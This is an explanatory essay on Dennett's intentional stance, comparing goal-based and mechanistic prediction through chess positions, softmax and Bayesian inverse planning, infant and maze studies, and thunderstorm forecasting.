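# The intentional stance: when to describe a system by its goals rather than its mechanism

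## What it means to describe a system by what it wants

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, one that has beliefs about its situation and acts to get what it desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in 1971. He also described two other ways of predicting, from a thing's physical makeup and from its design, and argued that people switch among all three depending on what they need to know. People can often use more than one for the same system. A programmer can describe a chess program by its code, an opponent can describe it by its goals, and both may correctly predict its next move.

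People use different kinds of information to predict different systems. A forecaster who predicts where a thunderstorm will be in an hour uses its present position, the wind, the state of the surrounding air and the physics that connects them. Someone who predicts that a thermostat will turn on the heating when the room cools may know nothing about its wiring, only what thermostats are for and where the dial is set. A spectator at a chess game predicts that a player whose queen is attacked will move it, defend it, or perhaps give it up for something better. He does this without any data on her neurons, using the position on the board, the rules, and the assumptions that she wants to win, has seen the threat, and knows roughly what a queen is worth. If he learns that she has overlooked the threat, he should expect a different move, although nothing on the board has changed.

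Dennett first laid out his scheme in *Intentional Systems* (1971), a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*. He returned to it in *True Believers* (1981), which grew out of a lecture at Oxford and became the second chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary on the online forum LessWrong, Dennett regarded that chapter as "the flagship expression" of his position.

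### A chess computer from three stances

Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess-playing computer, as it looks to somebody who wants to know its next move.

Predicting from the physical stance means applying the laws of nature to the machine's actual physical state. In principle, this would work for a chess computer. One would trace the energy that enters with the opponent's move through every component until, on a machine of that period, type struck paper and printed a reply. Dennett calls this a pointless and herculean labor, because a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to track. But the physical stance assumes almost nothing about the machine, so it still works when the other methods fail. If the computer has no power or is standing in flood water, physics gives the right prediction at once. When a physical prediction fails, it is usually because the predictor measured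 too little or could not finish the calculation.

The design stance takes less work than predicting from a system's physical makeup, because one assumes that the system will work as designed and ignores what it is made of. Someone who has the chess program can follow its instructions by hand and work out its reply to any move. The system can be described at several levels of detail, with the smallest parts being strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. Simple devices take very little effort to predict. As Dennett remarks, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But a design-stance prediction assumes that every part does its job, so it cannot foresee a breakdown, such as the clock failing because it has been filled with liquid helium.

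*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) shows that Dennett uses "design" in two senses. Sometimes he means only that the parts of a thing have functions, and sometimes that a designer with intentions gave them those functions. Someone who uses an old flat iron as a doorstop can predict how it will serve without thinking about its maker. But if we reason that a chess program must have a routine for castling because its programmers wanted it to play legal chess, we are already predicting from wants, though the programmers' rather than the machine's. The paper proposes treating these as two separate stances. Only the weaker version, with functions and no designer, is a real alternative to describing things by goals.

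In that weaker sense, the design stance gives a mechanistic description when we specify the system's parts and rules. A mechanistic description here is one that predicts a system from its parts, its states and the laws or rules that govern them. The physical stance also gives a mechanistic description, but in finer detail.

An opponent who has no access to the program, or cannot follow it, can still predict the computer's move by taking the intentional stance. She works out which move would be most rational given the computer's goals, constraints and information, and expects that move. In chess, the goals are checkmate, winning pieces and defense, with some weighting among them, and the constraints come from the rules and the position. The information can include facts about the opponent as well as the position. Dennett writes that his own prediction might depend on whether the computer has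 information about his inability to see four moves ahead, or about his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. He thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, which left the intentional stance as the only method a human opponent could manage.

Predicting a machine's moves from its goals saves an enormous amount of work, but it relies on a strong assumption. The machine must function as designed, and the design must be close enough to optimal that the machine actually makes the best move. Dennett calls such predictions "very precarious". The predictor may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, or the goals may not single out one best move. A flaw in the program may also cause a blunder that the predictor could not have anticipated by thinking about good moves.

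The predictor may also be a weaker player than the program. Anyone who could always name a stronger program's next move could play as well as it does, so a weaker player cannot always predict the exact move but can still make rougher predictions. A typical position allows a great many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and a predictor who takes the intentional stance can pick out those few. The predictor can also foresee the result. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, argues that a program that wins however you move is reliably steering the board into positions where you are checkmated, as though checkmate were its goal. A stronger program's win is therefore easier to predict, even though its individual moves are harder.

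A person can take different stances toward the same machine. Dennett's opponent takes the intentional stance, his redesigner the design stance and his repairman the physical stance, but one person could fill all three roles in an afternoon without contradiction. According to Vermaas and colleagues, people usually switch stances for efficiency or accuracy. They move from the physical stance to the design stance, and from there to the intentional stance, to make predictions with less effort. They move back when the predictions turn out wrong, to the design stance when a system does not behave rationally and to the physical stance when its parts fail.

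The intentional stance has another limitation, which matters only when somebody wants an explanation as well as a prediction. Dennett bets that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The bet is safe, but it would be just as safe with any Martians able to hold a conversation, so winning it gives no information about how a mathematician's brain (or a Martian's) multiplies. The prediction assumes competence without explaining it. Dennett compares this to taking out a loan of intelligence, which a theorist must eventually repay by finding the mechanism that produces the competence. A chess player predicting an opponent's moves may never need to find that mechanism, but a psychologist or an engineer usually does.

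### The meaning of "intentional"

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines the term as aboutness. Beliefs have it because they can be about things such as icebergs, which are not themselves about anything. The word comes from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at something. Medieval philosophers coined it, and Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century, claiming that all mental phenomena and no physical phenomena have this feature. This sense is broader than the everyday one, in which doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. Believing that it is raining is an intentional state, although hardly anyone believes it on purpose. Dennett capitalized "Intentional" in 1971 to keep the two senses apart.

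Aboutness differs from ordinary relations, such as sitting on something, in two ways. First, its object need not exist. A person can sit only on a chair that exists, but, in Dennett and Haugeland's example, a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. Second, it depends on how the object is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler and you are sitting next to Jones, you are sitting next to the Mad Strangler whether you know it or not. But you can hope that Jones will marry your sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

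Both oddities occur in chess and affect prediction. A player can spend ten moves working toward a checkmate that the position does not allow. She can also want to take the undefended bishop without wanting to take the bishop that baits a trap, even though they are the same bishop. To predict that she will take it, one has to know how she sees the position, including what she has got wrong, and even a complete description of the board does not include that.

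Describing a system by what it wants does not require it to be conscious. Dennett imagines a mouse that can see two holes, one guarded by a cat and the other with cheese beside it. Anyone can predict that the mouse will head for the cheese, based on what it can see and what mice seek and avoid, without first settling whether mice are conscious. In 1981 Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behavior can be reliably and extensively predicted in this way, from the intentional stance. He thought it a virtue of the concept that deciding whether a machine qualifies is much easier than deciding whether it really thinks, is conscious, or bears moral responsibility.

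### Four claims behind "it wants"

Outside philosophy, people mostly take the intentional stance through everyday talk about what a system wants or is trying to do. They use this talk, or want-speak, to predict or explain the system, without making any claim about feelings. *The Intentional Stance*, an online textbook page, gives the example of a chess player who sees the computer threaten her knight and concludes that it wants to trap her into exposing her queen. According to the page, whether the machine literally has desires makes no difference to the game.

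That is right about the game. Elsewhere the difference can be large, because the same words can carry much heavier claims. Somebody who attributes a goal to the computer by remarking that it wants her queen might mean any of these:

1. Describing the computer as after the queen predicts its moves well.
2. The computer has inner states that represent winning the queen as a goal.
3. The computer feels a desire for the queen.
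4. What the computer wants matters morally, so that frustrating it counts for something.

Evidence for the predictive claim comes from comparing the machine's moves with what this and other descriptions would predict. Successful prediction does not establish that anything inside the machine represents a goal. For example, a chess program can play endings with only a few pieces left just by looking up each position in a precomputed table and playing the perfect move listed there. An opponent who assumes that the program wants checkmate will predict its moves very well, even though arguably nothing in it represents checkmate as a goal. Dennett makes the same distinction for people. He regards it as confirmed beyond doubt that human behavior follows the patterns that talk of beliefs and desires picks out. He treats it as a further hypothesis that the brain produces those patterns through inner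 states that match them one for one, and he finds the reasons for that hypothesis respectable but not overwhelming.

Examining a machine's mechanism may not settle what its states represent. Dennett and Haugeland describe a soft-drink machine that goes into a certain internal state when it accepts a U.S. quarter. If the machine is moved to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa had the same weight, size and composition, it will go into the same state for the local coin. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, where the coin counts as a slug, but correct in Panama, where the U.S. quarter is the slug. The mechanism is identical in both places, so what its state represents must depend at least partly on where the machine is and what people use it for. Many philosophers conclude that the states of artifacts get their meaning only from people, and would say the same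 of a chess computer's goal of winning. Dennett and Haugeland call this view persuasive but "not really an argument", and they reject the distinction it relies on between borrowed and original meaning.

Whether a system has feelings or moral standing is even further removed from whether its goals help predict its behavior. Dennett wrote in 1971 that we treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of whether they are conscious or belong to the community of moral agents, and he left the moral question to a separate paper. Conversely, a newborn baby very plausibly feels hunger and certainly matters morally, but one cannot predict much of what it does by working out its beliefs and plans. Most of what follows concerns prediction. The question of inner representation returns later, once there are ways to tell goals that help predict behavior from goals that don't.

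Current arguments about AI show why it helps to specify what is meant by saying that a system "wants" something. *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that when they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean it will behave as though it wants things, steering toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They do not mean that it must have human-style desires or feelings. Their claim is a fairly demanding prediction. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences at all. To answer that, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that their description predicts what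 these systems do better than the alternatives, not just repeat that they make no claim about feelings.

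## How to predict behavior from goals, step by step

In *True Believers*, Dennett sets out the intentional stance as a procedure. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. He works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want on the same grounds. To do this, he considers what the system has had a chance to learn and what would be good for it. Finally, he works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predicts that the system will do that.

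A chess position shows what each step contributes. In the diagram, capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and it is Black's turn.

```
8  .  .  .  r  .  .  k  .
7  Q  .  .  .  .  p  p  p
6  .  .  .  .  .  b  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  .  R  .  .  .  P  P  P
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

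White's queen has just taken a pawn on a7, and White is well ahead in material. Black has 25 legal moves. One of them, rook to d1, is checkmate because the rook attacks the king along the bottom row, White's own pawns block the king's escape, and no white piece can capture or block the rook. Another tempting move is to take the undefended rook on b2 with the bishop.

### From beliefs and desires to a move

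Treating Black as rational means expecting her to see what follows from what she knows. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances require. In practice, Black only has to be rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter to her at the moment, which in this position means seeing one move ahead.

Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Exposure to a fact is normally enough to attribute the belief. If somebody watched a gun being loaded, we need a very good explanation before we accept that he didn't know it was loaded. The relevance condition keeps the list short. Dennett could easily learn the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, but he normally doesn't, because he has no use for it. The predictor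 therefore credits Black, who is sitting at the board, with knowing the rules and the position of every piece, and ignores whatever she may know about the furniture.

The rule leaves out false beliefs, and Dennett requires a special history for each of those. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool reached that belief from true ones, such as that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. Suppose Black is playing blindfold and missed the announcement that White's rook moved from b1 to b2. She is right about every other piece, but she thinks that rook is still on b1, so she expects that moving her own rook to d1 would lose it. A predictor who knows about her mistake should not expect her to play the move, although it wins immediately.

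The predictor works out desires in a similar way. For people, Dennett starts with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Citing any of these usually ends a series of "why?" questions. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. Bizarre or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do.

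The point of chess is checkmate, so we take that to be a player's main desire and winning pieces to be a means to it. We therefore expect Black to move the rook to d1, whereas we would expect the bishop to take White's rook if we thought Black's ultimate goal was to collect pieces. Special circumstances could also change the prediction, for instance if Black is a mother who wants her son to win his first game.

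A person's statement of a desire is often the best evidence for it, but Dennett points out that language makes people more specific than they meant to be. For example, a diner who has to name a dish orders a two-egg mushroom omelet with half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy, though many other lunches would have pleased her as well. Once she has ordered, she has an interest in getting exactly that. Her order is therefore a better guide to what she will accept from the waiter than to what she would have chosen if the kitchen had been out of mushrooms.

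The belief and desire steps also depend on each other. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a group discussing AI in a pub where a television is showing football. Everyone in the group is exposed to both the discussion and the match, but those who care only about AI will leave knowing what was said and not the score. So the predictor needs a rough idea of what an agent wants before listing what it knows.

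The last step is to combine these into a prediction. Black wants checkmate above all, knows where the pieces are, and can see one move ahead, so she will play rook to d1. This narrows 25 legal moves to one. Dennett concedes that this sort of reasoning yields a decision in many cases but not all. When three or four moves are about equally good, we can't use it to work out how likely each one is, or how much to allow for a mistake.

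### Putting numbers on actions and goals

A common way to fill that gap is to let the probability of an action rise with its expected utility. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes, used here to state a goal precisely. The expected utility of an action, $U(a,g)$, is the average utility of its possible outcomes under goal $g$, weighted by how likely the agent takes each outcome to be. The softmax rule then gives the probability that an agent with goal $g$ takes action $a$:

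$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a',g)}}$$

The sum runs over the available actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ controls how reliably the agent picks better actions. When $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best one. A rule like this, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, is called a policy.

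To apply it to the chess position, let utility be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and suppose, for illustration, that checkmate is worth 1, taking the rook 0.5, and each of the other 23 moves 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, Black plays the checkmate, rook to d1, with probability 0.99. With $\beta = 2$, that probability falls to 0.19. Checkmate is still the most likely single move, but the 23 poor moves together are more likely. With $\beta = 0$, every move has probability 0.04. Choosing $\beta$ is a numerical version of Dennett's advice to start from perfect rationality and revise downward. However, it covers only haphazard errors, so agents who repeatedly make the same mistake need a different treatment.

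So far the predictor has known the goal and worked out the action. Usually he has to go the other way first, from actions he has seen to the goal behind them. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. It uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid g)\, P(g)$$

After we watch an agent act, the probability that it has a given goal is proportional to the probability we gave that goal beforehand, multiplied by the probability of those actions if the agent had it.

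Suppose a woman is crossing a station toward either the ticket office (goal A) or the café (goal B), and the two are equally likely at first. At each junction she can bear left or go straight. Left is the shorter way to the ticket office, so under A she bears left with probability 0.9. Both ways to the café are equally long, so under B the probability is 0.5. She bears left three times, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 under A and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 under B. The odds are now 0.729 to 0.125, or about 5.83 to 1, in favor of the ticket office, which gives A a probability of about 0.85.

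To predict what she does at a fourth junction of the same kind, the predictor averages the predictions from both goals, each weighted by its goal's current probability: 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84. Before he had seen anything, the same calculation would have given 0.70. If she instead goes straight on, which has probability 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B, the odds for A fall from 5.83 to about 1.17, close to even.

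The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If nine out of ten people in the station at that hour are going to the café, the same three left turns give the ticket office a probability of only 0.39. The calculation divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if she is going to a platform, which isn't listed, either the ticket office or the café will still come out as more likely. Her actions also can't distinguish between two goals that make them equally likely, such as the ticket office and a newsstand beside it.

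### How people infer goals from movement

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. Participants watched a small circle move around a 17-by-9 grid with walls and up to three lettered destinations. The model assumed that the agent receives a penalty for each step until it arrives (1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one), so a rational agent takes the shortest path. It used softmax choice to allow for imperfect steps and Bayes' rule to infer the destination from the agent's movements.

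In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that each stopped partway, and rated how likely each destination was. The most informative animations had a wall with a gap in it. When the circle went around this wall, people thought destination B was less likely than when the wall was solid, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. They were comparing the path with one the agent could have taken instead. If the circle then turned toward B, they quickly switched to B.

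Baker and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the circle had been heading for at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same circle and then rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between people's ratings and each of four models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models differ in what counts as a goal.

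| What the model allows a goal to be | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed place | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A place that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final place, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the circle last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row is a crude rule that uses only the latest step, and in the first experiment it did almost as well as the best model. The two made similar predictions for most of the animations, since a circle on a direct path to one place is also moving toward that place. They differed when the latest step was ambiguous between A and B but the earlier path was not. If the circle had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the crude rule produced about equal ratings.

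The models differed much more when predicting the next route. A circle that makes the same detour from several starting points probably has a reason to stop along the way, much as a person who regularly goes a few blocks out of her way home is probably buying groceries. In their ratings, people were more confident of a stop when the detour was longer and when more journeys passed through the same square. The model with one fixed destination always predicted the direct route, and the models with changeable goals predicted that the circle would keep changing goals.

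The correlations are impressive for such simple models, but no single model did best in all three experiments. The model with goals that may change matched people's judgments best in the first two, and the model with a stop on the way did so in the third. The best value of $\beta$ also varied, from 0.5 to 5. Baker and colleagues suggest that people assume different kinds of goal depending on what they see, and report that in each experiment the model that best matched people's judgments also best explained the circle's movements. Their suggestion is plausible, although they chose the best model for each experiment after collecting the data. They also expect people's ideas about goals outside the laboratory to be far more complex than any of the four models.

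Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used the same approach to predict what an agent would do after its surroundings changed. Babies seem to make a simple version of this prediction. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested this by measuring how long one-year-olds looked at a display, since infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016).

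The infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. The small circle sometimes made its old jump and sometimes went straight across. The straight path was new, so infants who had learned only how the circle moves should have looked longer at it. Instead, they looked longer at the familiar jump. Control infants, who had seen the circle jump with no obstacle in its way from the start, showed no such difference. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same pattern at nine months, and in a further study even after they removed cues that might make the circle look alive, such as moving by itself.

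The title of the 1995 paper credits the infants with the intentional stance, but Csibra and Gergely later argued for a weaker claim. To expect the straight path, an infant only needs to relate the movement to its end point and the actual obstacles, without supposing that the circle wants or believes anything. They call this the teleological stance, and compare it to saying that a chicken crossed the road to get to the other side, rather than that it wanted to be there. They also proposed a test. Children with autism have particular trouble attributing mental states, so they should pass the task if it requires no such attribution. Nobody had run this test when Csibra and Gergely wrote.

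The shortcut works as long as the agent and the observer know the same things. The models in the 2009 experiments also use it, since they assume that the circle can see the whole maze. Dennett's belief step matters most in cases like the blindfold chess player's, where the shortcut fails because her move makes sense only if you know that she is wrong about where a rook is.

Other evidence on infants is mixed. Gredebäck and Melinder (2011), in *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, found that four-month-olds' pupils widened when they saw an irrational feeding action, but only when the scene gave them plenty of context. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, challenged a 2002 claim by Gergely and others that 14-month-olds copy an odd action only if the adult chose it freely. They changed how eye-catching the surroundings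 were, got the opposite of the predicted result, and concluded that distraction explained the copying better. They didn't test the jumping circle, but their result is a reason to look for simpler explanations there too.

Both the maze experiments and the infant studies measure how people attribute goals, not whether the attributions are true. The circles followed paths that the experimenters had drawn, so they had no goals of their own. Baker and colleagues also told their participants that the circles were intelligent aliens, which settled in advance whether to treat them as agents. Even the experiment on predicting the next route scored the models by their agreement with people's ratings, since there was no real next journey to compare the predictions with. The work does establish that a few steps along a sensible-looking path are enough for people to make confident and orderly judgments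 about goals, even for things that have none.

### Predicting the outcome without the route

To test an attribution, we have to compare its predictions with what the system does, but we shouldn't expect those predictions to be exact. Dennett says that the intentional stance is notoriously bad at predicting a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words. It does much better with slightly less specific predictions, such as that the trader won't buy utilities today or that the politician will side with the unions against his party.

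Dennett illustrates the difference with a contest between a human and a Martian who can predict everything from physics. Both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. From her side of the conversation, the human learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss for dinner, and that she wants him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction but has to calculate every turn of the journey, including how the car slows at an intersection five miles away and so avoids a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian because the human knows none of these details.

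The prediction works because the husband deals with obstacles as they come up. He brakes for the other car, and if the first wine shop is closed he can try another, so many different journeys end in the same driveway. In forecasting a thunderstorm, by contrast, small errors about where it is now tend to grow with time. The husband's trip is a thought experiment, so it doesn't measure how often such predictions come true, and Dennett himself calls the bet a bit risky.

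The same thing happens when a spectator watches a player much stronger than himself. He can name her move in the position with the checkmate, but not in most others, as the last section explained, and his errors multiply over a game. If she makes forty moves and has six reasonable choices each time (Dennett's rough figure for a typical position), she could play about 10³¹ different sequences. The spectator has practically no chance of naming the one she will play, but he can still be nearly certain that she will win.

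The spectator expects her to succeed because he combines her goal with an estimate of her ability. The goal alone wouldn't justify that confidence, since her opponent wants to win just as much. Predicting an outcome from a goal always requires such an estimate. It was safe to bet on Mr. Gardner because most adults can easily drive home with a bottle of wine.

A predictor should state beforehand what outcome he expects, by when, and with what probability. If he predicts only that a player will "try to improve her position," he cannot be wrong and so learns nothing. He should predict particular moves only where the goal is enough to identify them, and he should not count every other unforeseen move as a failure, or he will reject good attributions of goals.

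He should also ask what he would have predicted without the goal. Suppose he gives her a 0.9 chance of winning, while a friend who knows nothing about either player gives her 0.5. Each win then favors his description by 0.9 to 0.5, and after three wins the odds are 5.83 to 1, as with the woman in the station. But suppose another friend looks only at her past results, finds that she wins nine out of ten games against similar opponents, and also says 0.9. Each win is then equally probable on both accounts, so no number of wins will favor one over the other. Chess ratings also predict from past results alone. Under the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 0.91 points per game, counting a draw as half a point.

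I think this objection is correct, within limits, because a forecast that she will win is poor evidence that her goal explains anything, even if the forecast keeps coming true.

The two accounts predict different results when something other than her usual result would best serve her goal. Suppose it is the last round of a tournament and a draw is enough to give her first prize. Based on her record, she still has a 0.9 chance of winning, which leaves at most 0.1 for a draw. A predictor who thinks she wants the prize might put the chance of an early draw at 0.8. If she agrees to a draw after fifteen moves, that game favors his description by at least 8 to 1, more than three wins did against the friend who knew nothing.

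Her record of wins also doesn't help predict which of 25 legal moves she will choose when one of them is checkmate. A fuller record could allow equally good predictions if it included how she plays in final rounds and how often she has taken a checkmate when she had one. But somebody would have to collect those results for each new kind of situation, whereas a predictor who knows her goal can forecast her play in a situation where nobody has seen her before.

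## Checking whether a mechanistic description is enough

Some mechanistic descriptions also work in new situations, and for these we should ask whether a goal adds anything. Forecasters, for example, have worked for decades on predicting thunderstorms without needing to attribute goals to them.

### How forecasters predict a thunderstorm

To predict a storm a few minutes ahead, forecasters mostly assume it will continue as it is. Software finds the storm on a series of radar images, measures its speed and direction, and projects its path forward in a straight line. If a storm is 40 km west of a town and moving east at 50 km an hour, it should arrive in 48 minutes. The *African Satellite Nowcasting Intercomparison Project ASNIP Final Report* (2026) describes a similar, widely used tool that identifies storm clouds in satellite data and predicts their movement over a short period. Extrapolation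 is quick, but storms grow and decay, so forecasts of summer thunderstorms can lose most of their accuracy within about half an hour.

The surrounding winds also help predict where a storm will go. According to a forecasting page from Luther College, most thunderstorms move with the steering wind, an average of the horizontal winds over the storm's depth. *Examining Relationships between Environmental Conditions and Supercell Motion in Time* gives a more specific rule for supercells, storms with deep, lasting rotation. They start out moving in the direction of the average wind in the lowest 6 km of the atmosphere, at two-thirds of that wind's speed. Forecasters can use such rules as far ahead as they know the winds, which is usually much further than they can follow a single storm.

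For longer forecasts, forecasters use numerical models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the equations of physics to calculate how wind, temperature and moisture will change. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Nowcasting Guidelines* define "nowcasting" as locally detailed forecasting up to six hours ahead. According to other WMO guidance, numerical models take over from extrapolation as forecasts extend further ahead. Models with a grid fine enough for individual storms commonly forecast a day or two ahead, but they may correctly predict storms in a region tomorrow afternoon and still put them over the wrong towns. In an older lecture, *Thunderstorm Nowcasting*, Wilson expected that forecasts of hail, flooding rain and damaging winds would be specific enough to act on only within about six hours.

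Forecasters now also have statistical models that learn from past weather. A radar model that the AI company DeepMind published in 2021 forecast rain up to 90 minutes ahead. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned global model alongside its physical one. The learned model forecasts large weather systems about two weeks ahead, but its grid points are roughly 30 km apart, so a single thunderstorm can fit between them. Like physical models, learned models predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier states, without using goals. A forecaster can therefore do without the equations of physics and still have no reason to describe a storm by its goals.

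### What "the storm wants to go east" adds

Describing a system by its goals adds something to a mechanistic description if it correctly predicts behavior that the mechanism doesn't explain. Suppose a forecaster sees a steady west wind at every level and says that the storm wants to go east. He is right about where it will go, but he inferred the supposed desire from the wind, and if the wind had been from the south, he would have said that the storm wanted to go north. The desire adds nothing to his forecast because he can learn it only from the wind, which is already enough to predict the storm's path. It would add something if, for instance, it correctly predicted that the storm would keep heading east after the wind had changed.

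A supercell's rotation can make the storm turn aside from the wind, and somebody watching might well think that it had a will of its own. The US National Weather Service's *Background Material* on these storms reports that they sometimes move at a large angle to the average wind, and that a few have even moved against it. The rotation makes the storm propagate at right angles to the wind shear, which is the change in wind between lower and higher levels. In 2000, Bunkers, Klimowski and colleagues presented a method that predicts a supercell's motion by adding this sideways propagation to the average wind.

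Suppose the average wind carries a storm east at 15 meters per second, the shear also points east, and propagation adds 7.5 meters per second to the right, which is south. In an hour, the storm will move 54 km east and 27 km south. Some storms split in two, and the half that propagates to the left will end up 27 km north instead of south. To describe this in terms of desires, we would have to assign the two halves opposite desires, and we would need to know which way each half was rotating to decide which desire to assign it.

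Forecasters can even make this calculation before a storm has formed, as Zeitler (2005) explains. They need only a hodograph, a plot of the wind at successive heights. So a mechanistic forecast can also cover cases nobody has seen before, which was the main advantage of knowing the chess player's goal.

The mechanistic account has gaps. *Examining Relationships* found no significant association between the atmospheric conditions it considered and how long a new supercell takes to turn right. Saying that the storm turns when it decides to wouldn't help a forecaster predict when it will turn.

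### Hard to predict, with or without a goal

Storms are hard to predict partly because they are chaotic, so small differences in their starting conditions grow until two forecasts that began almost identically disagree. If the error in a storm's predicted position doubled every 20 minutes, an error of 1 km would become 8 km after an hour and 64 km after two. To forecast one hour further ahead with the same accuracy, a forecaster would need initial measurements eight times as good.

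When a mechanistic forecast is no longer reliable, a description in terms of goals won't necessarily do better. The storm's supposed goal only ever indicated a direction, and the forecaster can still estimate that better from the wind.

A clock pendulum is easy to predict. If we hang a second pendulum from the end of the first and swing them hard, the motion becomes chaotic, and soon nobody can predict where the lower weight will be. But we have only added a rod and a weight, and supposing that they want something doesn't help us predict their motion.

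A chess program is hard to predict for another reason, and describing it by its goal does help. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) granted that if we have a program's complete listing, we could in principle find out what it will do by simulating it, without any concept of belief. In practice, we may be unable to observe the program's current state, or the simulation may be a billion times too slow. Beliefs and goals may also support general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish. For example, an opponent can be confident that a strong chess program won't give its queen away for nothing, even in positions nobody has run it on.

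| System | Is its mechanism hard to predict? | Does a goal improve the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No. Its length and current swing are enough. | No. "It wants to hang straight down" adds nothing to gravity. |
| Thunderstorm | Yes, beyond a few hours. | No. The wind already gives the direction. |
| Thermostat | No. Two switching temperatures are enough. | Hardly. It helps somebody who doesn't know the switching temperatures. |
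| Chess program | Yes, for an opponent who can't run the code. | Yes. It narrows the legal moves to a few good ones and helps predict the result. |
| Person | Yes. Nobody can measure a brain in enough detail. | Yes. It predicts where she will go and what she will do if something gets in her way. |

Some of these answers depend on who is predicting. A programmer with a fast copy of the chess program can run it to get the next move, so knowing the program's goal doesn't help predict that move. The table's answers are also rough. Scoring the mechanistic and goal-based descriptions on the same cases would show how much a goal helps.

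### The lectern

Describing a system by its goal has to improve the prediction, because accuracy alone is too easy to achieve. In the lecture on which *True Believers* is based, Dennett supposed that the lectern was a fully rational agent that believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted above all to stay there. He could then correctly predict that it would stay put. Dennett disqualifies the lectern anyway, because everybody already knew it would do nothing and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit.

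Lightning is a harder case. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so Dennett could protect his water pump by making a better path more obvious. This advice is useful to somebody who knows no electrical theory, but a rule of thumb about current and easy paths to ground would give the same advice without treating lightning as something that can be tricked. Dennett thinks the intentional strategy works a little in such cases, even when we are sure that it works for the wrong reasons.

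### Bennett's unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett set a stricter test that he called the unity condition. A goal explains a system's behavior only if there is a set of occasions on which the system did what it thought would achieve the goal, and no single mechanistic rule covers them all.

A thermostat set to 68°F fails this test. We can describe all its behavior by saying that it does what it can to keep the room near 68°F. We can also say that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66°F and opens when it rises to 70°F, and explain why without mentioning 68°F as a goal. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, concludes that the description by goals is false. When one rule competes with one goal, he prefers the mechanistic explanation because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely.

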